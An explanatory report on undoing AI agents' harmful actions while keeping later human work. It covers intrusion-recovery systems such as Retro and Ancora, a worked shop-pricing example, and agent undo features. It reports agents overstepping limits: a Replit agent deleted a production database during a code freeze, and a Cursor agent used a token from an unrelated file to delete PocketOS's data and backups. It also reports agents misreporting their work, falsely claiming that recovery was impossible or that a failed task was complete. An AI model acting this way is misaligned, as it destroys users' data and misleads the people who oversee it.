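# Undoing an AI agent's harmful actions while keeping later human work

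## When an agent's mistake is mixed into other people's work

Selective repair removes a harmful action and its effects from a computer system while keeping the rest of the work done since. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers wanted to clean up a machine after a break-in without losing the work its owners had done since. Their method, selective re-execution, records what every program did, removes the intruder's action and reruns only the later work that the action affected. Ordinary businesses that use AI agents now face a similar problem. An agent with valid credentials can accidentally damage a company's database in seconds, and employees may keep making changes to the damaged database for days before anyone notices.

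An agent, in this sense, is a language model run in a loop by software called a runtime. The model only takes in text and produces more text, so it needs the runtime to act. The runtime builds the model's input, which usually includes the user's instruction, the conversation so far and a list of tools for tasks such as searching files, querying a database or sending email. Sometimes the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request to use one of these tools with the details filled in. The runtime carries out the call, adds the result to the next input and runs the model again, until the model's output marks the task as done. A one-line instruction can lead to dozens of tool calls that no person reads before they take effect.

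Each turn of the loop builds on the turns before it, so an early misunderstanding tends to travel. The blogger Jack Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, retells the case of a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command that should have created the folder failed. The agent carried on as if it had worked, moved the files one by one to a place that did not exist, and so destroyed them. It then listed the old folder, found it empty, and reported that this stage of the job was complete. (The user has since deleted the original post, so the story is second-hand.)

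The usual remedy for this kind of damage is a rollback, which returns a system to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state at one moment. Restoring a backup is the most familiar example. A checkpoint holds the whole state without recording who made which change, so a rollback erases everything done since, whoever did it. Replit, a company whose agent builds software from plain-language requests, says in documentation quoted by the technology news site The Stack that a rollback discards the user's own edits as well as the agent's, plus any database changes and the agent's conversation history.

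Restoring to a more precise time does not solve this. Many databases write every change to a log, and an operator who has an old copy and the log can rebuild the data as it stood at any chosen second. The hosting company Railway offers this as point-in-time recovery, for incidents that fall between two scheduled backups. It recovers work done between the last backup and the mistake, but not work done afterward, because the rebuilding follows the log in order up to the chosen time and cannot skip one user's changes and continue with the rest.

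### Forty prices

Suppose a shop keeps its products in one database, which staff, scripts and agents all use. On Monday an agent updates 40 product prices from a supplier's spreadsheet, but it misreads one column and gets 12 of them wrong. Ana then rewrites the descriptions of 5 of the 40 products. Ben creates a bundle of two products and prices it by adding their listed prices, one of which is wrong. Every night a script builds the shop's price list from the database. On Wednesday a second agent emails 3 quotes that use wrong prices, and Ana notices one of the 12 wrong prices and corrects it by hand. On Thursday somebody finds the agent's error.

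By then the database still has 11 wrong prices. If the shop restores its copy from Monday morning, before the agent ran, it removes those 11 but also loses the 28 prices that the agent got right, Ana's 5 descriptions, Ben's bundle and Ana's correction. That is 35 pieces of sound or mostly sound work. All 40 products return to their old prices, so somebody must do the whole update again. The 3 emails with wrong prices are still in the customers' inboxes. If the shop kept its only record of those quotes in the database, the rollback erases that too, and the customers have a record of what the shop offered but the shop does not.

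The opposite approach is to leave the database alone and type in the 11 correct prices. In a shop this small, a sensible person would probably do that first. It would fix most of the direct effects, meaning what the agent's action itself changed, but miss some of the indirect effects, meaning what later actions changed because they used its results. The price list will be corrected the next time the script runs, but Ben's bundle price will stay wrong. It is stored as an ordinary number, and nothing about it shows that one of the two prices he used was wrong when he calculated it, so somebody has to know, or find out, that the bundle depended on that price.

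Selective repair aims to put the shop in the state it would be in on Thursday if the agent had read the column correctly on Monday and everyone had otherwise done the same work. For each item, that state is as follows.

| Item on Thursday | After a rollback to Monday morning | Goal of selective repair |
|---|---|---|
| 28 correct price updates | Gone; old prices return | Keep them |
| 11 wrong prices still standing | Gone; old prices return | Replace them with the prices in the supplier's spreadsheet |
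| 1 wrong price that Ana corrected | Her correction is gone; the old price returns | Keep her correction |
| 5 new descriptions | Gone | Keep them, including any on products whose price changes |
| Ben's bundle | Gone | Keep the bundle; correct its price |
| Nightly price list | Shows old prices after the next run | Build it again from the repaired prices |
| 3 emailed quotes | Still with the customers | Make sure the customers learn the right prices |

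The standard is less definite than the table makes it look. If Ana typed in the supplier's figure, her correction and the repaired price agree. If she chose a different figure, there are two defensible prices for one product, and calculation can't decide between them. Ben's case also involves a guess. He may have picked those two products because the total came to a round number, and at the right price he might never have offered the bundle. Software can recalculate the total, but Ben has to decide whether the bundle is still a good idea. No repair to the database can undo the emails. The shop can only send another one, since, as Vanlightly points out, nobody can unread an email.

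When the damage is a plain deletion, operators already recover just the deleted data by hand. *Deleted Project Restoration*, a runbook from the software hosting company GitLab, describes how staff bring back a single project. They restore a full backup of the database, bring it forward to a chosen moment, export the missing project and import it into the live system. Other customers' projects are unaffected, but some of the deleted project's data, including its container images, stays lost. GitLab also keeps a second copy of its production database eight hours behind the live one, so that staff can recover more quickly from deletions caught early.

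The procedure works because the deleted project is missing from the live system and a good copy exists elsewhere. The shop has no such copy. Its Monday backup has 40 old prices but none of the 12 correct ones, and it has no record of Ben's bundle or what the bundle depended on.

### Replit and PocketOS

Two real deletions show when rollback helps and when it does harm. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. The agent deleted his live production database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. It then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one anyway. In his posts from that week, reproduced by the news site LatestLY, he wrote that Replit had been wrong "and the rollback did work".

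Fortune (2025) reported instead that he recovered the data manually. The rollback version is better supported, since Replit's spokesperson also said in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that checkpoints reversed the deletion and that the agent had "hallucinated" that restoring was impossible. Replit afterwards had the agent search the company's documentation so that users would get more accurate answers about restoring data, and began to separate development databases from production ones automatically.

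Rollback suited Lemkin's case because he found the deletion quickly and, during a freeze, nobody else should have been changing anything. Returning to the last checkpoint therefore probably lost him little. PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to run their reservations, payments and customer records, fared worse. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened on 24 April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a practice copy of the system. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held both the production database and its backups, so a single command deleted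 both in nine seconds.

Crane restored the newest copy he could reach, which was three months old. Every reservation and new sign-up since then vanished from the database. It was Saturday morning, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild the bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories at Stripe, the payment processor. The restore had not affected these outside records, so they still covered the missing months. But Stripe also went on billing some of PocketOS's newest clients, who no longer had accounts in the restored database. Crane expected that sorting this out would take weeks.

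Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored all the data within an hour on the Sunday evening, using internal emergency backups that customers cannot see, according to *Αδιανόητο* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. Crane confirmed the recovery in a post of 27 April, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" of every customer's data, whether or not the customer has asked for backups. The agent had used an old route into Railway's systems that deleted data immediately, with no undo, and made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on deletions by that route, matching its dashboard. On the Saturday, more than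 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

In both cases, the person who most needed the data wrongly believed for a while that it no longer existed. The agent itself had told Lemkin this. Vanlightly concludes that recovery should rely on records and controls outside the agent, because whatever confusion led it to do the damage is likely to spoil its attempt at repair. A handful of anecdotes cannot establish how often that happens, but the advice takes little effort to follow, and the Gemini case is a clear example of the problem. The agent could not restore the files because it was wrong about where they were.

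Deletions are easier to deal with than overwritten values in one respect, because people notice them quickly. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. IT Brew reports a less obvious kind of mistake, described by CJ Combs, a consultant who helped set up an agent for a cleaning company. Employees upload forms for finished jobs, and the agent decides whether each form updates an existing record or starts a new one. If it chooses wrongly, it can overwrite a good record and leave an inaccurate timeline, which may affect what people get paid. Nothing stops working, so the staff have no reason to look. This case is much closer to the shop's 12 prices than either of the famous cases is, and the longer such an error goes uncorrected, the more later work depends on it.

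Even PocketOS faced some of this problem by Sunday evening. Railway's copy could not have held anything from after Friday afternoon, when the volume disappeared, so it would have lacked the bookings that Crane and his clients pieced together on Saturday and any new ones they had taken since. Somebody had to add those to the recovered database, or they would be lost too.

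## How selective re-execution repairs a compromised computer

On 28 August 2011 the administrators of kernel.org, which distributes the source code for the core of the Linux operating system, noticed that somebody had broken into their servers 17 days earlier. According to Kim (2014), *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history*, the site stayed offline for more than a month while the administrators, who were skilled security professionals, investigated. They then reinstalled every suspect server and restored the last backup from before the break-in, losing everything people had added since.

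*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents Retro, a prototype built at MIT that applies selective re-execution to a single Linux machine. The machine starts in a known good state and performs a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. The root action, aₖ, is the earliest one that has to be removed for the harm to disappear. Retro aims for the ideal repaired state, which is the state the machine would reach if it started from the same good state and ran the sequence again without aₖ, with each later action running on the state left by those before it. The intruder's later actions disappear too, because the program that performed them never starts.

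Following the definition literally would mean restoring a checkpoint from before the break-in and repeating every action since then except aₖ. Kim points out that if the break-in were a month old, this would mean repeating a month of everybody's work. Retro reaches the same state by repeating only the actions that removing aₖ affects, and it needs a detailed record to find them.

### The record

Retro adds a module to the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that programs use to reach files, the network and each other. Programs do this through system calls, such as a request to read a file or start another program. The module logs the calls that connect programs to files, the network or other programs, along with each call's details and results. Retro also keeps checkpoints of the file system, for instance one a day.

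The log and the checkpoints together form the action history graph. It contains data objects, such as files, and actor objects, such as running programs. Each actor has an ordered list of the actions it performed, and each action links to the objects it read and the objects it wrote.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the graph with an attacker named Eve, who adds an account for herself to the password file, which lists every user account on the machine. The administrator then adds an account for Alice to the same file, and Alice logs in. Both the command that created Alice's account and the program that handled her login read the file that Eve had changed. Anyone who simply follows these links forward from Eve's change will conclude that everyone who has logged in since depends on Eve.

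Retro avoids this by refinement, which means recording the same thing at more than one level of detail. The login program uses a standard function to look up one user's entry in the password file. Retro records that lookup as a separate actor, with the name it searched for and the entry it returned. If Eve's line is removed from the file, the lookup has to run again, but it still returns the same entry for Alice, so the rest of her login does not have to be repeated. Similarly, Retro records each file name in a shared directory separately, so that two programs do not look connected merely because both keep temporary files there.

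The finer record is reliable only if the lookup function affects the login program solely through the entry it returns. An attacker who found a bug in the function could violate that assumption. For directories, Retro also keeps the coarser record and uses it whenever it cannot rely on the finer one.

### The repair loop

After finding the root action, an administrator reboots the machine to clear anything still running in memory and gives Retro the action's name. Retro then replaces the action with a harmless one. An unwanted write to a file becomes a write of zero bytes. If a user accidentally launched a malicious program, Retro substitutes a standard program that does nothing. The rest of the repair is a loop, simplified below.

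```
repair(root action, replacement):
    put the replacement where the root action stood in the record
    roll back every object that the root action changed
    mark those objects as under repair

    while some recorded action that read or wrote
          an object under repair is still unchecked:
        a = the earliest such action
        if a's inputs are the same as in the record
           and the rollback erased nothing that a wrote:
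            skip a
        else:
            roll back a's inputs and outputs to just before a
            run a again
            mark whatever a changed as under repair
```

Retro decides whether to skip a call partly by checking whether its inputs have changed, a check that Kim and colleagues call a predicate. Predicates keep the repair from spreading through the whole machine. Retro stores a short fingerprint of the data that each call read, so it can detect a difference without keeping a full copy. In one of their tests, the intruder had changed the administrator's password. The repair touched 1 process, 2 functions and 4 files with predicates, compared with 430 processes, 20 functions and 274 files without them.

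The other half of the test preserves legitimate work. When Retro restores the password file to a checkpoint from before Eve's change, it also erases every later edit to the file, including legitimate ones whose inputs never changed. The loop therefore repeats those writes on the restored file and leaves out only Eve's. This takes little computation because Retro can repeat a single write without rerunning the whole program that made it.

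Sometimes Retro does have to re-run a whole program, and it must start from the beginning because it has no checkpoints of running programs. It uses shepherded re-execution, which runs the program under a debugging interface that halts it at every system call. At each halt, the repair software can either perform the call or return the logged result. Once the program's behaviour matches the original run again, the repair can stop there. In the example, Eve had added a line to a script for typesetting documents, so that anyone who used it also started her malicious program. Retro removes the line and runs the script again for each person who used it. The script's calls to the real typesetting programs are identical to the recorded ones, so those programs need not run again. The call that started Eve's program is missing this time, so Retro cancels the recorded call and everything that followed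 from it.

Even ordinary programs do not always produce the same result when run again. The command that created Alice's account also assigned her a user number, which depended on whether Eve's account existed. If Retro had rerun the command without Eve's account, the command would have chosen a different number, and Retro would have had to repeat everything Alice did in her session. Kim and colleagues made a special case of that command, so that during a repair it first tries to give Alice her old number.

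Some effects have already left the machine by the time of the repair. If a command would now print something different on a user's screen, Retro emails that user a comparison of the old and new output, which is a compensating action. If a program would now send different network traffic, Retro stops and lets the administrator choose how to proceed. The administrator can ignore the difference, which is right for the intruder's own connection, or have Retro send the new traffic and wait for a reply, which suits requests that are safe to repeat. The administrator can also carry out the exchange by hand.

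### The nightly price list

The nightly price list is the easiest to repair this way of everything in the shop that the 12 wrong prices affected, because an ordinary script produced it. The method would need a record of the database as detailed as Retro's record of the password file, down to the price of a single product. Retro had no component that kept one. Chandra, Kim and colleagues later built one for Warp, a successor to Retro that can return parts of its database to an earlier version (*Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*, 2011).

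The shop's repair also differs from Eve's in what replaces the root action. Removing the agent's 12 wrong writes would restore the 12 old prices, but the shop wants the supplier's new ones, so the wrong writes have to be replaced with correct ones. Warp is a precedent for this too, because its administrators can apply a security fix to past executions.

Once the right prices are known, the loop goes through the week in order. It returns the 12 prices to their Monday morning values and writes the supplier's figures. It does not process the agent's 28 correct updates or Ana's 5 descriptions, provided the record shows that Ana edited only the descriptions. The script's Monday night run read all the prices, and 12 of them now differ from the recorded values, so the script runs again and writes a new list. The same happens with Tuesday's run. On Wednesday Ana typed a new figure for one of the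 12 prices. The rollback erased it, so the loop writes it again. Wednesday night's run then reads the 11 corrected prices and Ana's, and produces the list the shop should have had on Thursday morning. A script that only counted the shop's products would not run again, because none of its inputs changed.

The loop has to repeat Monday's and Tuesday's runs, even though each night's list replaces the last, because something else may have read Monday's list on Tuesday and needs to be given the list it would have found. The shop's other readers are harder to handle. Ben and the second agent both looked at a wrong price, and the loop would stop at both, because a person can't be re-executed and the second agent might write a different email if it ran twice.

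Kim and colleagues tested a case similar to the script's. An attacker altered records in a small database that SQLite, a common database program, stored as a single file. A legitimate user later ran a script that updated other records in the database. Retro restored the file to its state before the attack and reran the script without human help. The test involved only one script and one file, though, whereas the shop's staff, scripts and agents all use the same database all week.

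### Ten attacks

Kim and colleagues tested Retro on 10 attacks, including the database case. Two came from a honeypot, a machine put online to attract intruders, which let anyone log in as administrator with any password for three weeks. The researchers designed two more to be difficult, including Eve's. The other six came from the published tests of Taser, the best earlier system. Taser rolls back everything that an attack may have influenced, which discards legitimate work. Its users can limit this by telling it to ignore certain kinds of influence, but it can then miss parts of the attack. In the database case, three of Taser's four settings undid legitimate work and the fourth left some of the attack in place.

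Retro repaired the machine completely in all ten cases. Kim and colleagues count six that needed no help from a person, two in which someone had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and two in which someone had to redo work by hand. But their case-by-case results show only five that needed no help, because in the password case someone had to tell Retro to ignore a conflict over the administrator's own login.

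One of the two manual cases involved a faulty browser plugin. Retro could not repeat the browser's exchanges with other computers, and the tester chose to ignore them, knowing that the browser had saved nothing worth keeping. In the other, much more serious case, the attacker had replaced the program that everybody uses to log in to the machine remotely, so every later session depended on the attack. The repair involved 530 processes and 303 files, and predicates did not reduce either number. Retro also could not replay the sessions from its record, because each new login uses new encryption keys, so the administrator would have had to redo three sessions by hand. Kim and colleagues concede that this would be impractical on a real system, and suggest that an administrator could instead use Retro's list of affected files to guide their checks.

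These tests included little legitimate work. In the honeypot cases and the two designed attacks, an administrator added an account for Alice, who logged in and typeset a document. The results are good evidence that the loop works, but they do not show how many questions a person would face after a busy office had worked for several days.

Recording slows the computer and takes up disk space. On a machine with one processor core, a site for submitting conference papers ran 35 percent slower with Retro, under the load of the last half hour before a real deadline, and would have produced about 4 GB of logs a day. Two extreme workloads, compiling the Linux kernel over and over and serving small web pages as fast as possible, slowed by 89 and 127 percent and produced 100 to 150 GB a day. Using a spare core for logging cut the slowdown to between 18 and 33 percent in the extreme cases and to almost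 nothing for the conference site. Repair was fast when the damage was small. Undoing one unwanted line in a log file took 0.3 seconds, or 4.7 seconds when the record was 10,000 times larger.

### Ancora

The method is harder to apply to a busy web application, which handles many people's requests at once and mixes their actions together in the logs. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *ANCORA* that a graph of the whole machine, like Retro's, becomes too tangled to analyse there. Their system, Ancora, first separates the log into individual requests. Small additions to the web framework, the general-purpose software on which developers build such applications, write a marker with the request's number into the log whenever work on a request begins or resumes.

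Once somebody identifies a malicious request, Ancora follows the programs that the request started, and the programs those started, to find every file they wrote. Database changes are harder to trace because an application usually keeps a few database connections open and lends them to requests in turn, so the database's log does not show which request caused which change. But only one request uses a connection at a time, and common databases assign each connection its own worker. Ancora can therefore identify a request's changes from the connection and the times the request used it. It then restores the database from a clean backup and reruns all the logged changes in order, except the malicious ones.

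Peng and colleagues tested Ancora on 10 web applications and 20 known vulnerabilities, with up to 150 simultaneous connections. They report 99.9 percent accuracy, counting a request's recovery as accurate only if it covered exactly the right operations. They compared Ancora with *Sanare* (Matos, Pardal and Correia, 2023), which uses deep learning to guess which request caused which database change. Sanare's average accuracy on database changes fell from 74 percent with one connection to 24 percent with 150. In one trial, the attack made two database changes and one file, among 5,398 database writes and 2,128 file changes from 385 requests. Ancora found exactly those three. Sanare found the two database changes but missed the file and wrongly attributed 13 legitimate database changes to the attack. Peng and colleagues did not run Retro, so they did not test their criticism of it experimentally.

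Ancora also had lower overhead than Retro, though on different workloads. Responses took at most 19.8 percent longer, and restoring a database with 1,000 changes to replay took 9 seconds on average. However, it stored about 580 KiB per request, or nearly 60 GB a day for a site with 100,000 daily requests.

Ancora's speed and accuracy come partly from its narrower aim. It repeats the recorded database commands but does not run the application's code again. If a command does a calculation inside the database, such as adding 5 percent to a price, it uses the restored price and gives a corrected result. If the application did the calculation and sent only the answer, Ancora writes the same answer again. In the shop, it would remove the 12 wrong prices but then restore Ben's bundle with the same total as before. It would also leave the current price list unchanged, because the agent never wrote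 to that file. Ancora's accuracy figure measures how well it traces an attack's direct effects and excludes most indirect effects, which Retro's loop is designed to repair.

### Six premises

Kim writes that Retro's approach works in well-contained environments, where the record captures every dependency and repeating an action gives the same result. He considers it a poor fit for systems with a lot of user interaction or many outside connections. His description rests on six separate premises, and an AI agent could undermine any of them.

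1. The record is complete, and the offender cannot alter it. Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker never gains control of the kernel, the checkpoints or the logs, and they call this potentially dangerous, since new flaws in the Linux kernel keep coming to light. Peng and colleagues make a similar assumption about their logs. The record also has a limited life, because Retro deletes its oldest logs when it needs the space. With a 2 TB disk it could reach back about a year on the conference site but only two weeks under the extreme workloads. An offender need not be hostile to destroy the means of repair, either. The agent at PocketOS deleted the backups too.

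2. Someone can name the root action. Retro includes a tool that helps an administrator trace a symptom back to its origin, and Ancora relies on an intrusion detector or a human analyst. In Warp, an administrator can instead supply a security fix, without having to find the attack at all. Chandra's doctoral thesis, *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications* (2013), adds that the same techniques can undo attacks that took advantage of an old configuration mistake, if the administrator can point to the request that caused it. The shop's case is closer to that one than to a break-in, as it involves an authorised request that turned out to be wrong.

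3. Affected later actions can run again. Repetition is so dependable for some programs that Retro saves space by not logging the data they handle. Its authors chose the compiler and the linker, which turn source code into finished programs, because the same input always gives the same output. Alice's user number is a reminder that not every program is like that, and a language model can give different outputs for the same input.

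4. Software can recognise unaffected actions and skip them. This was easy for Alice's login, because the program needed one entry and the record showed which. It fails when the damage reaches something that everybody uses. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that people will soon notice any intrusion with effects across the whole system. They think this reasonable because most attackers want to stay hidden, and sweeping changes would give them away. An accident involves no such caution, so an agent's mistake could just as easily be in data that the whole company reads.

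5. Other people's later work can be separated from the harm. Kim calls a situation a conflict when a user's past action no longer makes sense in the repaired state. Suppose Eve creates an account and an administrator, not knowing whose it is, changes the account's home directory. Removing Eve's account leaves the administrator's change with nothing to apply to, while keeping the change would mean keeping part of the attack. Retro leaves such decisions to a person.

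6. Effects outside the system are few, or somebody can compensate for them. Retro can email a user about a changed screen, but no software can undo a decision that the user has already based on the old one. A later system by the same group, Aire, passes repairs between web services, but only if the other services cooperate. Ancora can list the malicious requests that went to outside services such as payment companies, and leaves people to deal with them.

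## Undo and damage confinement in agent runtimes since 2024

Retro was designed for rare break-ins, but agents make mistakes during ordinary work, and runtime developers have started to offer undo as a routine feature. Nearly all of these features restore all or part of a system to an earlier state. They differ in how much they revert, which determines whether Ana's and Ben's work survives.

### Checking results after the agent has acted

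Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for undo in agent runtimes in *GOEX*. They argue that people find it hard to check an agent's code or commands before they run, and easier to judge the result afterward. They accept that for an audit report it might be better to check the process.

Letting an agent act before a person reviews the action is reasonable only if someone can reverse a bad result, or if a bad result can't do much harm. Researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, built a runtime called GoEx that offers undo for the first case and damage confinement for the second. Damage confinement means limiting in advance what an agent can affect. For example, a user might let an agent read email but not send it, or accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank account.

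GoEx confines agents mainly by controlling their credentials. It searches the user's request for the name of a service, so a request that mentions Slack, a workplace messaging service, unlocks only the user's Slack credentials. It also runs the agent's code in a container, an isolated environment that holds only the files and keys the task requires. Such a container might have kept PocketOS's agent from reaching the access token it used. It would not have prevented the shop's mistake on Monday, because the shop's agent needed access to prices to update them.

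To undo calls to web services, unlike changes to files and databases, GoEx keeps a table that pairs each call with one that reverses it. If a call has no entry, the language model proposes one, and GoEx records whether the reversal worked. Patil and colleagues admit that this guarantees nothing, but they aim for the model to be wrong at most once about each call. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the calls in it.

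GoEx can undo changes to files and databases in two ways, reversal and versioning. In reversal, the model writes an undo command for its action, and GoEx tests both in a container, on a copy of the files or on a miniature database that the model also writes. Versioning uses ordinary software instead of a model-written command. For files, it uses the version-control system Git, which covers only one directory. For databases, it uses a transaction, a group of changes that stay provisional until somebody commits them. Unlike a model's undo command, versioning guarantees that the changes it covers can be undone, but other database users may have to wait until the transaction ends.

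Neither method suits the shop. With versioning, the shop would have to keep Monday's transaction open until somebody found the error on Thursday, and Ana could not have edited the same products in the meantime. With reversal, everyone can keep working, but the model writes its undo command from the original command and, typically, a description of the database's tables. If the original command set a price to $19.99, neither contains the old price, so the runtime would have to save the old values before running the command. IT Brew reports similar advice from Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC, who recommends leaving critical updates to scripts, which can create an "undo file" describing the original state.

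If the shop had saved the old prices, running the undo command on Thursday would restore all 40, discarding the 28 new prices that the agent got right and the one that Ana had corrected. Ana's 5 descriptions would survive because the command changes only prices. Ben's bundle would also survive, with its wrong total.

Patil and colleagues report no measurements of GoEx. They note that people may learn of an agent's mistake only after other work has been built on it, but GoEx cannot find that work. They suggest giving every agent session an identifier, so that an operator could later find and roll back that session's actions. They also propose grouping actions into commits, so that a runtime can undo one group without keeping a version for every action.

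The groups would depend partly on which actions commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order, and Patil and colleagues want services to declare this about their calls. This matters for selective repair because, if A and B commute, reversing A after both have run leaves exactly what B alone would have produced. The agent's price updates commute with Ana's new descriptions but not with Ben's calculation, since he would have got a different total if he had added the prices before the updates.

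### Checkpoints in coding agents

Coding agents work mostly on files, which are easy to version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a checkpoint before each user prompt, and the user can later return the files, the conversation or both to that point. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code tracks only changes made with its file-editing tools, so a rewind does not restore a file deleted with a shell command. It also misses most edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. Saved files expire, by default about 30 days after the session last saved one, and Anthropic advises users to keep their permanent history in Git.

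Other coding agents, including CodeBuddy Code, also don't track changes made by shell commands, according to CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)*. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes one way to cover them. Bui's open-source agent, OpenDev, keeps an undo log of the agent's file operations. The log misses changes made by shell commands, so OpenDev also takes a Git snapshot at every step, separate from the developer's own history.

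A log of edits omits some of the agent's changes, while a snapshot also includes everyone else's changes to the same files. Claude Code's narrower tracking has the snapshot's problem on a small scale. It normally ignores changes that a person makes outside the session, but Anthropic warns that it may capture them in files that the session also changed. Rewinding such a file would then undo the person's edits too.

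Checkpoints also cannot undo an earlier change while keeping a later one. In a developer guide, Anthropic gives an example in which one prompt reorganises a file and a second adds tests. Rewinding to the second prompt's checkpoint keeps the reorganised file and removes the tests. No checkpoint holds the tests without the reorganisation, so a user who wanted only the tests would have to separate them by hand.

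If the shop kept its catalogue in a single file and Monday's agent had edited it with an editing tool, a rewind would erase all of Ana's and Ben's work, just as restoring Monday's backup would. If the agent had instead changed a database through a shell command, the rewind would leave the database as it was, keeping Ana's and Ben's work but also the 11 wrong prices.

Two recent systems keep better records. *Tracybot* (2026) describes a tool that takes snapshots just before and just after an agent's edits, so that the difference between them contains only the agent's changes. The tool is meant to trace code back to the prompt that produced it, and it does not undo anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents a file system that by default takes a snapshot after every command an agent runs. The agent can go back to any snapshot, and the abandoned changes stay in the history,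 where a user can examine them and the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake. A system like this would keep the shop's record of the three quotes, although somebody would still have to look for it.

### Rewinding the agent's memory

Restoring only the files leaves the agent's context, the input to its model, describing steps that the rollback erased. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the context and the files together. Its runtime saves both at every call to the model. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The runtime restores that checkpoint, adds the note to the context and lets the agent continue. For the steps before the checkpoint, it uses recorded replay, which returns the stored outputs and results without calling the model or the tools, so replaying a step that sent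 an email doesn't send it again.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks they adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task has a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and reports only the first failure. A run ends when the agent meets every requirement or fails the same one five times in a row. The researchers compared four strategies, with three runs of each.

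| Strategy | Tasks solved with GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved with GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again, with notes on earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Carry on, with a monitor model approving each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind's lead over starting again is statistically significant with GPT-5.4 but not with GPT-5.4 mini. The monitor's poor result with GPT-5.4 gives some support to Patil and colleagues' argument for judging results afterward, but this was only one small monitor, and it made little difference with GPT-5.4 mini.

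When Zhuang and colleagues rewound the agent's context but not its files, GPT-5.4 solved 43.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 62.2 percent with no rewinding. The agent was then working in a directory full of changes that were missing from its context. When they rewound only the files, it solved 65.9 percent. Without the note, it solved 51.2 percent, probably because it repeated its mistakes.

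One task shows where rollback works best. An agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of image files, six of them deliberately broken, without changing any. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, and the program replaced the six broken files with valid ones. When the agent continued from that point, it created new broken files, but their contents did not match the originals. Each restart brought back the originals but threw away the finished repairs, and all 26 new attempts failed. AgentRewind returned to the moment before the cataloguing, kept the repairs and completed the task.

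In that task, everything worth keeping came before the mistake, whereas in the shop most of it came afterward. A program checked each submission, so the agent quickly learned that something was wrong, but nobody in the shop noticed the scale of the error until Thursday. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind depends on outside checks like that program.

They also note that AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so it does not undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes in programs running elsewhere. If a Git repository occupies the top level of the workspace, AgentRewind restores the repository's files but not its history, so commits that the agent has abandoned remain. It also does not restore empty directories or most file permissions.

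If a shop kept its catalogue as a file in the workspace, AgentRewind would do the same damage as the coding agents' checkpoints, because restoring a checkpoint reverts or deletes later changes to the files it tracks, whoever made them. If the catalogue were in a separate database, all of Ana's and Ben's work would survive, but so would the wrong prices. The agent's context would go back to Monday, before the update, but the database would not. This mismatch did very badly in the benchmark.

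### Undoing actions in reverse order

A runtime can't take a checkpoint of a system it doesn't control, but it can keep a list of its own actions there and reverse them one at a time, starting with the most recent. Suppose an agent changes a price from $10 to $12 and later to $15. The runtime saves the old value each time, first $10 and then $12. Writing those values back in reverse order sets the price to $12 and then to $10, its original value. The original order would leave it at $12.

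*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of this kind in a system whose agents repair faults in cloud services. The researchers call their safety rule transactional no-regression. The system scores the severity of the fault as a weighted sum of active alerts, breaches of the service's promised performance and lost capacity. One agent then attempts a repair of up to 20 commands. If the score afterward is no higher than before, the system keeps the repair. Otherwise another agent reverses the commands from last to first, and the first agent can try a different repair.

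The rule allows a repair to make things worse temporarily. In one illustration, moving work off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, and the system keeps the change. In another, a faulty software version raises the score from 15 to 30, and the system goes back to the state that scored 15.

The guarantee depends on every action having an undo. STRATUS refuses actions that have none, or replaces them with recoverable ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Either policy would have helped PocketOS, provided the agent could not bypass the runtime. Chen and colleagues accept that not every change in a cloud system can yet be undone perfectly, especially changes that involve outside parties.

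On two test suites, STRATUS solved repair problems at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that the evidence for rollback and related practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems rather than live ones. It found only one study of agent applications in production, apart from studies of agents that operate clouds.

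The shop's error would pass the severity test because twelve wrong prices raise no alerts, slow nothing down and take no machines out of service. The score would not change, so STRATUS would keep the update. Ana and Ben would lose nothing, but only because the undo would never run. STRATUS also avoids the problem of mixed work by letting only one of its agents change the system at a time. Chen and colleagues say they are exploring whether a model could choose to undo only some of the listed actions, which would be closer to selective repair.

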